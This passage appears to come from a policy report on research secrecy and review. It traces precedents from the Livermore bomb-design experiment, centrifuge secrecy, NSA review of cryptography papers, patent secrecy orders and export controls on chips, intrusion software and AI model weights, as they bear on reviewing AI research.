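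The physicists could use only open literature, with unclassified computing and technical help. Livermore, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, isolated them from its weapons designers and required them to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. They still needed full security clearances because, as the laboratory's briefing noted, their own design would be born secret, meaning classified as soon as it existed.

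Their imaginary country could afford only one material, so they first had to choose between uranium and plutonium. A uranium gun bomb like the one used on Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been much quicker to design. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was more efficient and partly because it was a more interesting problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and staged a "hypothetical test" of the final one in April 1967, after about three person-years of work.

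Livermore judged that the design would have worked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson recalled hearing that its yield would have been of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb was too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck, and the plans were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from.

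The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic bomb design from a capable government by the mid-1960s, but weaker evidence about what secrecy had achieved earlier. The physicists noted that, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and had a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since 1945. Officials had chosen to release much of that literature. The team also worked only on paper, so they didn't have to cast plutonium or shape explosive charges, which take practical skill that people mostly learn from each other. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so secrecy about hydrogen bombs may have mattered more.

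The same report estimated that the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of plutonium. These would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. The design had taken a few young physicists three years, including time spent learning the subject. On these figures, the plutonium was far harder to get than the design.

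The effect of secrecy is hard to measure because the government has controlled both nuclear information and fissionable material since 1946. No country has controlled one without the other, so there is nothing to compare. The lack of any known terrorist bomb, which Mark and Scher cite, is therefore weak evidence that secrecy works. Most countries that could build a bomb have never tried, which suggests that politics also helps explain why more countries don't have one.

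Secrecy also overlaps with control of material. Centrifuges make bomb material, so if secrecy about them works, the result is a shortage of material. The centrifuge is probably the best available test of whether secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, because many countries pursued it after the United States had classified it. American officials also worked to get allied governments to keep their centrifuge research secret, and Burr (2015) traces that effort up to 1960. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch contractor, took European centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme.

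Other countries built centrifuges without stealing a complete design. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. By Kemp's count, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with resources that many developing countries could now match. The centrifuge had hardly changed, while ordinary engineering had steadily improved. According to MIT News, Kemp concluded that even today's controls would not have stopped those programmes.

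Kemp's finding partly supports both sides. If access to technology was a real constraint until the 1970s, secrecy may have helped to delay some countries for ten or twenty years, though equipment controls and the state of local industry would also have contributed. That delay then ended, and further secrecy could not restore it. Overall, nuclear secrecy probably slowed countries that lacked both good spies and strong engineering, more by hiding how to make fissile material than by hiding how to build a bomb.

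### What secrecy cost, and the defenders' reply

Critics of the centrifuge policy could point to a commercial loss. For two decades the United States had been essentially the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist world. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge research, and by 1973 they had three pilot plants under construction. Abajian and Fishman complained that American companies could not plan properly because the commission still kept secret the detailed cost information that investors would need to see. The government's diffusion plants needed 6,000 megawatts at full capacity, enough to power Philadelphia, San Francisco and Denver together.

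Secrecy may have helped the United States lose its lead in enrichment, but it was not the only cause. Abajian and Fishman, who as industry executives had a direct interest in looser rules, also listed the huge cost of a plant, antitrust review and possible competition from the government as obstacles. Later decisions did further damage. The Department of Energy installed some 2,000 centrifuges in Tennessee and Ohio, then shut the project down in 1986 in favour of a laser method whose development ended in 2000, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

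Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that Livermore's researchers could describe their progress only in general terms, and that colleagues in Japan, Germany and elsewhere had to wait until the 1990s for a more detailed look at results from its main laser. Secrecy also made it harder to argue for declassification. When two Livermore physicists, Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, sent the regents of the University of California a memo about declassifying fusion research, the Department of Energy immediately classified it. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

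Inventors had little prospect of being paid for their losses. The Atomic Energy Act gave them no right to compensation when an invention was classified as Restricted Data, although they could apply to a government board for awards and royalties. The board had considered only 40 applications by 1980, when the Department of Energy was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. These figures cover only people who had an invention to protect, and nobody can count the projects that scientists never started because they expected trouble.

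The defenders answered that the potential harm was much greater than any of these losses. In 1963 the commission's staff considered declassifying commercial technology that also had nuclear uses, but rejected the idea because they thought it would encourage the spread of weapons and might tempt scientists from secret programmes to take their ideas to industry. By contrast, they thought the commercial secrets of power reactors would lose their value over time, and that losing them would not seriously threaten the country. Large companies often accepted the trade-off. In 1964 the commission consulted the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, about Part 26. The forum worried mainly that officials would let competitors see its members' proprietary information, and its participants were pleased with a revised draft that gave more protection.

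The case for secrecy is strongest where the civilian benefit is small. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* notes that cheaper laser enrichment would do little for consumers, since enrichment typically makes up no more than 5 percent of the cost of electricity, while the risk of spreading the technology could be significant but is extremely hard to evaluate. Some groups that usually campaign for openness agreed about the danger, including FAS, whose newsletter had criticized the SILEX classification. FAS joined other arms control advocates in opposing the plant's licence. They objected to the use of the process itself, even with its details kept secret.

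## What happened when the United States tried to review cryptography research?

Cryptography is the closest precedent for reviewing research on algorithms. A cipher needs only mathematics and something to run it on, with none of the scarce material a bomb requires, so officials who wanted to restrict ciphers had to restrict ideas.

Until the 1970s few people outside government worked on codes, and the National Security Agency (NSA) could ignore those who did. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography". Before their paper, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. Diffie and Hellman proposed using two related keys, one to encrypt and another to decrypt. The House Committee on Government Operations compared this to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting messages in and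 keeps the one for taking them out private. Diffie and Hellman had seen no classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon found a practical way to implement the technique, the RSA algorithm, which they published in 1978.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, about a symposium it was planning. He warned that presenting the cryptography papers might expose their authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Meyer worked for the NSA, but he signed as an IEEE member and gave only his home address. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the institute went ahead with the symposium, and faculty advisers presented some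 graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

But Meyer had a legal argument. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern weapons exports, covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Disclosing such data to a foreigner at a symposium inside the United States counted as an export. Published data were exempt, but under a footnote, anyone who wanted to publish had to get government approval first. On a strict reading, researchers might break the law by publishing a paper without approval, even though they could freely send it abroad once it was in print.

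In February 1980 the State Department announced that the footnote did not require prepublication review and that the rules did not cover basic theoretical research. The rules still covered algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", so the status of the most important papers remained unclear. By September the department had issued no licences that year for exporting cryptologic technical data. Researchers were apparently either doing work the rules did not cover or ignoring the rules.

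### How a secrecy order works

The NSA had firmer power over people who applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order forbidding him to discuss the device's principles with anyone except federal agents. He also had to name everyone who had received his technical report, although the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage. The patent office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

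Bobby Ray Inman, the admiral who ran the NSA, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in open literature. He had approved the order on Nicolai's scrambler himself. His reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when it was unsure.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed both orders. Congress had first authorized such orders in 1917, for wartime only, and the 1951 Act extended them to peacetime. Patent examiners with security clearances first screen every application against lists of sensitive fields supplied by defence agencies. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived, so screening accounted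 for at most 43 orders.

If the government doesn't own a share in the invention, a defence agency must next conclude that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The patent office can point out that the invention is already in print, but it cannot refuse the agency's request. The government has not released the criteria that agencies use, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

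The order silences the inventor and also stops the patent. The patent office describes three types of order in USPTO (2025). One permits patent filings in certain countries but blocks disclosures that would be unlawful exports. Another treats the contents like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Examiners continue to assess the application but stop at the point where they would otherwise grant the patent. The order remains in force even if the inventor abandons the application.

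An order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Before 1979 agencies didn't need to renew orders, because Congress had let them run for as long as the national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950. That emergency officially lasted until the late 1970s.

An inventor who objects to a secrecy order can petition the patent office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the petition fails, the inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Three appeals reached the secretary's department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the patent office rescinded the order before the secretary ruled. The patent office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and about twenty to modify one or allow some disclosure.

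An inventor who breaks an order faces a fine and prison, and may also lose the patent because the office can treat the application as abandoned. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone under the Act's criminal provision.

The Act also entitles inventors to compensation for damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. The House committee judged this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. Officials held that an inventor who had meant to sell only to the government lost nothing if it didn't buy. An inventor with a civilian market had to prove what the invention was worth while forbidden to describe it to customers. David Pelton Moore, for example, had interested the United Mine Workers in financing production of an explosive he made with rubber. An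 order issued in March 1956 ended those talks. The order lasted about a year, and Moore never found out which agency had asked for it.

The latest count is 6,543 secrecy orders in force in fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. Private inventors received 18 new orders that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, using patent office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Both totals exceed the 6,149 in force at the end of 1958, the peak of the Act's first three decades. New orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in fiscal 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports only about 50 a year, out of some 600,000 applications. That is close to the 45 issued in 2020 but well below the numbers for 2023 and 2024.

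Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) notes. The published figures count private inventors separately only among new orders, and their share varies widely:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
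| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Over the five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about one in nine. The recent growth therefore came mostly from inventions in which the government already had a stake.

The Act subjects private work to compulsory review, but it did little to control cryptography. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. In 2024 it sponsored two of the 356 new orders. A researcher can also avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Inman acknowledged that if Davida had chosen to publish in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

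### Why the NSA wanted a law and accepted a voluntary scheme

Inman thought this gap was dangerous. In January 1979 he gave what he called an unprecedented public speech, arguing that the government had too little power over nongovernmental cryptography. Secrecy orders required a patent application, export rules covered only equipment and closely related data, and the criminal law on codes protected information that was already classified. None of these stopped an American mathematician from publishing a new cipher, or a way to break an old one, in an American journal.

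He feared that foreign governments would learn from such papers that their codes were weak and replace them with codes the NSA couldn't read. He also worried that outsiders would rediscover the principles behind American codes and help others attack them. A paper could do damage long after its publication, because a cipher machine can remain in service for decades. In 1982 the United States was still using some equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030.

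Inman wanted a narrower version of the authority that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information. His proposal would have amounted to legally enforceable review of mathematics, but it would have covered only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have borne the burden of proof, judges would have reviewed its decisions, and anyone who lost money would have been promptly compensated.

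The agency had also tried to gain influence through research funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funded much academic computing research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had examined a similar claim two years earlier and found no basis for it. One of the officials said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but its staff refused to accept secret reasons for rejecting a project.

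In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman explained publicly that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. By Wallerstein's account, the agency had also concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused NSA money because he feared the agency might classify his work and cut off his funding if he objected.

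The foundation funded him that December, on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to sixty days. This prepublication review was binding, but only on people who took the grant. When the condition came up for Rivest, MIT objected to the wording because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists. The foundation negotiated new terms with the university.

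Meanwhile, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. The group first met in March 1980, and its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Because the evidence was secret, the counsel asked the others to accept provisionally, and on faith, that open cryptography could endanger national security. In May the group voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without deciding whether to recommend one.

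The group considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected the idea partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. Inman had similarly told Congress that he didn't think regulation would work unless the people it regulated agreed to it.

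The group therefore recommended the voluntary manuscript reviews that the NSA went on to run. The agency would promptly return each paper, ask for any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result or decline to take part.

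Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He had already told Congress that a programmer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau, who was outside the group, criticized the agreement as the end of mathematicians' freedom from restraint.

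By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It found security problems in two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. This was a light burden for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The record suggests that researchers will cooperate with a competent reviewer who rarely objects. But it is little guide to what would happen if the reviewer often tried to stop publication, because that was never tested on a large scale.

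The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could be published before anyone stopped it, because authors sent their papers to the agency and the journal at the same time. The agency expected this risk to grow as more researchers entered the field. Wallerstein warned that the arrangement might not suit other sciences, where there are more papers and no single agency has comparable expertise. This warning applies especially to AI research, which is far larger today than cryptography research was in 1982.

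### How encryption stopped being a munition

While the study group dealt with papers, the State Department continued to license exports of equipment. The United States had put cryptography on its list of munitions in 1954. An exporter had to apply to the department's Office of Munitions Control, which sent the application to the NSA for a technical evaluation. If the NSA approved, the office checked whether the sale was consistent with foreign policy. The controls even covered devices using the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government had published in 1977 to protect civilian data.

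At first the commercial stakes were small. American companies exported cryptographic devices worth $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, nearly all of them designed to keep speech private. But businesses were beginning to need encryption for electronic payments and stored data. The Commerce Department commissioned a study that took those needs into account, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981).

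The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials also used export licensing rules on technical data to restrict what academics could present at open scientific meetings inside the United States, since foreigners might attend. NSA reviews of material for such meetings, and contract clauses requiring prepublication review, led to disputes with universities.

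By the early 1990s the growth of the internet and online commerce had made encryption part of ordinary software. American companies often had to sell weaker versions abroad to satisfy the export rules. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that spread online. Opponents of the rules printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts.

The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but allow the government to decrypt them with a court order. The White House called this "a voluntary program" in a statement quoted in ACM (1994), a study by a panel of the computing society. The government would now accept public use of strong encryption, as long as it could still read the messages. Civil liberties groups, companies and scientists objected, and the administration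 abandoned the chip by 1996.

Later in 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods. Companies still needed licences for many exports. In 2000 the administration removed most restrictions on encryption in retail products and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and copy.

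Several pressures pushed in this direction at once, and their effects are hard to separate. Commerce probably mattered most. Export licensing cost the country little when sales were $1.8 million, but the cost rose sharply once every software company wanted encryption in its products. The 2000 reform also relaxed the rules most for retail software, as one would expect if lost sales had prompted it.

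Those losses were harder to justify because foreign customers who couldn't buy strong encryption from American companies could look for it elsewhere. The main ideas of public-key cryptography had been in print since the 1970s, so programmers in other countries could build strong products without American help.

The internet created most of the new demand and made controls on software much harder to enforce than controls on machines, since anyone could copy a program across a border at almost no cost. That difficulty helps explain why the government gave up on controlling open-source code, which nobody could realistically recall.

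Lawsuits added pressure but probably weren't decisive. Daniel Bernstein won a ruling in 1996 that source code is protected speech, but the administration kept requiring licenses for encryption for years afterwards. It issued the 2000 rules before an appeals court decided Peter Junger's similar case.

### Failure or delay?

If the review was meant to keep the science out of public hands, it failed. The NSA never got the law it wanted. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group published the most important ideas, and the orders on Davida and Nicolai lasted only months. The study group's scheme was voluntary and began after public-key cryptography was in print. People now use strong encryption whenever they bank or shop online.

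The other reading is that the controls may have worked fairly well, if their aim was to slow the adoption of strong encryption so that the NSA could keep reading foreign messages. Almost 25 years passed between Diffie and Hellman's paper and the reforms of 2000. For much of that time American companies, which dominated the software market, sold weaker encryption abroad than they could have. Foreign governments and criminals who relied on those products were presumably easier to spy on.

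The second reading is plausible but hard to check, because the benefits are secret. Inman told Congress in 1980 that publication in the United States had led to documented losses of vital information, but he couldn't describe the cases in public. Companies would also have taken years to build encryption into their products even without export rules, so the controls did not cause the whole delay.

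The delay also harmed security. Wallerstein pointed out that banks and other businesses needed strong encryption to stop foreign agents from sabotaging their data, so too much secrecy could make the country less secure.

Any time gained came mainly from controls on products. A company had to ask permission before selling an encryption device abroad, and it risked losing sales if it disobeyed. Licensing could therefore slow the use of an idea that every specialist already knew. The NSA was much less successful at containing ideas, even though it began with a long lead. Inman said in 1980 that none of the ideas that had emerged from public research were new to the government, which had usually examined them years earlier. Government secrecy had not stopped outsiders from finding them independently.

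## How far do export controls reach into computing and chip research?

The export rules that slowed the sale of encryption apply to knowledge as well as products. Most computing and chip research falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, rather than under the State Department's arms export rules.

In these regulations, "technology" means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, which is narrower than science in general. A control list describes sensitive items by their technical parameters. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's place on the list, the destination country, who will receive it and how they will use it.

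The deemed-export rule applies the same test when technology is released to a foreign national inside the United States, and it treats the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency as the destination. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. According to *Export Controls and University Research*, a brochure from the Bureau of Industry and Security, criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

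### A graduate student in a chip laboratory

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa joins an American university laboratory that is developing gate-all-around transistors. The most advanced chips use these transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The know-how for making gate-all-around transistors is on the control list.

A university needs no licence to teach a foreign student in a graduate course on high-speed chips, because the regulations do not cover instruction in catalogue courses. The worked answers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) apply this exclusion even when a professor discusses unpublished results in class. The university also needs no licence if the student joins the professor's research, provided the group is free to publish the work and intends to. The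 law counts such work as fundamental research, however advanced the transistor.

Then a chip company offers the group its confidential manufacturing recipe, on condition that nobody publishes it. The company may now need a licence before she sees the recipe, even though the group's research has not changed. If the company let the group publish everything it supplied, it would not need a licence.

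A machine that the group invents and describes in print carries no restriction. But Berkeley Lab's *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access* warns that if the group buys a machine containing proprietary technology, export controls can apply to any access that would show a foreign student how it works. Controls can also cover what she remembers, because under the 2012 answers a researcher who applies American know-how in a laboratory in China is exporting it, and needs a licence if it is controlled.

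If the government refused a licence to share the recipe, the professor could give that part of the project to an American student, because export law restricts who may learn something but doesn't restrict the research.

### The dispute of the early 1980s

Export controls once covered basic science. A Commerce Department consultant told Physics Today in 1981 that "technical data" included basic scientific information in the 1950s. A scientist writing to a colleague overseas was supposed to stamp the envelope to show that the letter needed no licence.

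In 1980 the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for an American Vacuum Society conference on magnetic bubble memories, a way of storing computer data. The society had to withdraw invitations to several visitors from the Soviet bloc. That autumn FBI agents questioned the organizers of the society's national symposium, which went ahead because the society was going to publish the proceedings. The Commerce Department also told Cornell University to guarantee that an expected Eastern European visitor in electrical engineering would learn nothing that was not already public. Cornell thought this unfair and hard to enforce, so it cancelled the visit, as Physics Today reported.

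There was also a dispute over chip research funded by the Pentagon. Congress had directed the Pentagon to control its programme on very high speed integrated circuits under the arms export rules. In December 1980 the programme's director, Larry Sumney, told contractors that papers on manufacturing processes needed review before publication. Papers on basic research did not, but he said his office preferred "that only US citizens participate" in that research. At the time, about a third of first-year physics graduate students in the United States were foreign. Sumney later said that all the programme's university work so far counted as basic, so the publication rules did not apply to it.

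The best-known clash came in August 1982, at a San Diego conference on laser communications and infrared optics. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organizers a telegram warning that some talks might break export rules. The next morning, Defense Department officials called speakers to a hotel room one at a time and asked whether the Defense Department had paid for the work and whether the speaker had clearance for the paper. One industrial engineer said that nobody told him to withdraw, but that he thought about the penalties and "was scared enough to pull" his presentations. *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (Physics Today, 1983) reports that participants withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. A newspaper report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, puts the figure at more than 90 of some 500.

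No official had formally banned those papers. The rules were vague and the penalties severe, so a warning was enough. Withdrawing papers did not always keep much from view. At a meeting in New Orleans the following February, an Army scientist withdrew a paper on optical fibres for missiles after his command labelled the subject sensitive, and the other speakers in his session withdrew theirs too. Yet Hughes Aircraft displayed its fibre-guided system in the exhibition hall throughout the meeting.

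The Defense Department relied mainly on a classified list of critical technologies, some 700 pages long, to decide what was sensitive. Physics Today named AI for breaking codes, planning targets and interpreting photographs among the department's most sensitive subjects, along with computer-aided circuit design and three-dimensional chips.

### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the dispute by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel represented more than universities, since its members included a former director of the NSA and four executives from high-technology companies. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to weapons,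 but that very little had come from universities and open publication. The panel worried more about the practical skill a visitor picks up over months in a laboratory than about papers.

It concluded that the government should leave nearly all university research unrestricted and classify the small part that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between the two it saw a narrow "gray area". Research could fall there only if the technology met all of these conditions:

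- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel's example of grey-area research was work on large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research could merge directly into manufacturing. Even there, it would have allowed only mild restrictions, written into the funding agreement. The government could bar citizens of named countries from the project. It could also ask to see manuscripts and would have 60 days to request changes, but could not require them. The panel opposed using export rules for government-funded grey-area work at universities.

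Modern AI research would probably meet the first condition, and much of it would meet the second, since a training method is a production technique for a dual-use product. The fourth is the hardest to meet when the rival is China instead of the Soviet Union. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan 2026), by a former White House official for research security, cites an Australian think tank's finding that Chinese institutions lead in 57 of 64 critical technology fields. By the panel's reasoning, restricting American work in a field where the rival already has its own source would do the United States more harm than good.

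President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Such research is to stay largely open, and the government must use classification where national security requires control over federally funded work. The directive drops the panel's middle category, so an agency worried about a university project has to classify it or leave it open.

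The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the policy in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) but called this exception a second, subtler "out" that needed watching. When the White House sent the directive to cabinet officers, the accompanying memorandum stressed that agencies kept their statutory powers over unclassified information, according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. How much freedom researchers gained therefore depended on the Commerce Department, which was then redrafting its export rules on research.

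### What the exclusions cover

The rules that eventually emerged are generous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, as it stood in January 2025, exempts from the export regulations results that researchers are free to publish and intend to publish, whether they work in a company's laboratory or a university's. A related exclusion covers most material that is already public and lets authors send a paper to a foreign journal or present it at an open conference without a licence.

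The main limit is that the exclusion protects the results of research but not what goes into it, as the student's case illustrates. The other limits depend on secrecy. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or catch its own confidential data. But if researchers accept a restriction on publishing the results, or a government agency can withhold permission to publish, the work stops being fundamental research until the restriction ends. A company that chooses to keep a finding proprietary brings it under the regulations.

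An AI company that posts a new training method online therefore puts it beyond export control, however dangerous it is. The same method stays subject to export control if a competitor keeps it secret. This makes export law a poor model for a review regime, whose purpose would be to stop researchers who are determined to publish.

Export controls still apply to some published material. Published encryption source code stays under the regulations unless it meets certain conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also controls files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Both rules cover working files, so they don't apply to a paper explaining how a cipher or a gun works.

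### Later attempts to control computing

Governments have since tried several times to bring new computing technology under export law. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export control lists, added an entry on "intrusion software", which is code that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or direct such code and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

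That last part covered ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and explains the code privately to the program's maker. If the maker's engineers were foreign, the explanation might need a licence. The exclusion for published work was little help, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

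When the Commerce Department proposed to adopt the entry in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. After many similar objections, the department withdrew the proposal for revision, and the United States returned to its partners to renegotiate the entry. In December 2017 the group exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The amended controls took effect in the United States in March 2022, with a further licence exception for much legitimate security work. Although hardly anyone defended the spyware, separating the trade in it from security research had taken more than eight years.

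Congress set a broader task in Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The government must also weigh what other countries are developing and how controls would affect research in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department asked for comments on fourteen categories of technology. The AI category listed neural networks, reinforcement learning and language processing, which together cover most of the field.

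The controls that followed were much narrower. A Federal Register (2019) rule adopted controls that the Wassenaar countries had agreed on for a few "recently developed or developing technologies", including cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. In January 2020 the department placed a temporary control on one kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images. Fischer and colleagues found that by March 2021 the department had imposed new controls on very few emerging technologies. They noted that broad controls could shut foreign students out of research projects and hurt American companies abroad.

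China also restricts the export of some algorithms. In August 2020, it added technology for recommending content to its catalogue of restricted exports, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses what TikTok users see. Chinese researchers could still study recommendation algorithms, so the listing is a precedent for controlling the transfer of an algorithm, not for reviewing research on it.

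The United States went furthest in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted any model whose weights were public, and any closed model less capable than the best public one. It did not restrict the research behind the models. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected that the rule, which also limited chip sales to most countries, would burden companies and damage relations with allies.

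### The controls that remain in late 2026

The main American controls on AI are on hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, and it expanded the restrictions a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The administration has since loosened the terms for exporting some chips to China. The 2022 rule also requires Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants develop or produce advanced chips. But the licence requirements it created for the chips do not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners in the United States, so they add little to the limits on what foreign engineers there may learn.

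A September 2024 rule reaches further into research. It added 18 entries to the control list, according to Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), and created deemed-export requirements for quantum computing, aerospace and the development or production of chips with gate-all-around transistors. A company needs a licence to share this transistor technology with any foreign employee or contractor who joined after September 6, 2024, whatever their nationality, according to Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024). A general licence covers people the company already employed, provided the company reports to the government each year. The student in the earlier example could freely publish her thesis on these transistors, but a chip company that later hired her would need a licence before showing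 her its own process.

Controls on chip-design software have been less stable. Since 2022, exporters have needed licences for software made specially to design gate-all-around chips. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department told the leading suppliers that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China more generally. It dropped that requirement in July as part of a trade truce.

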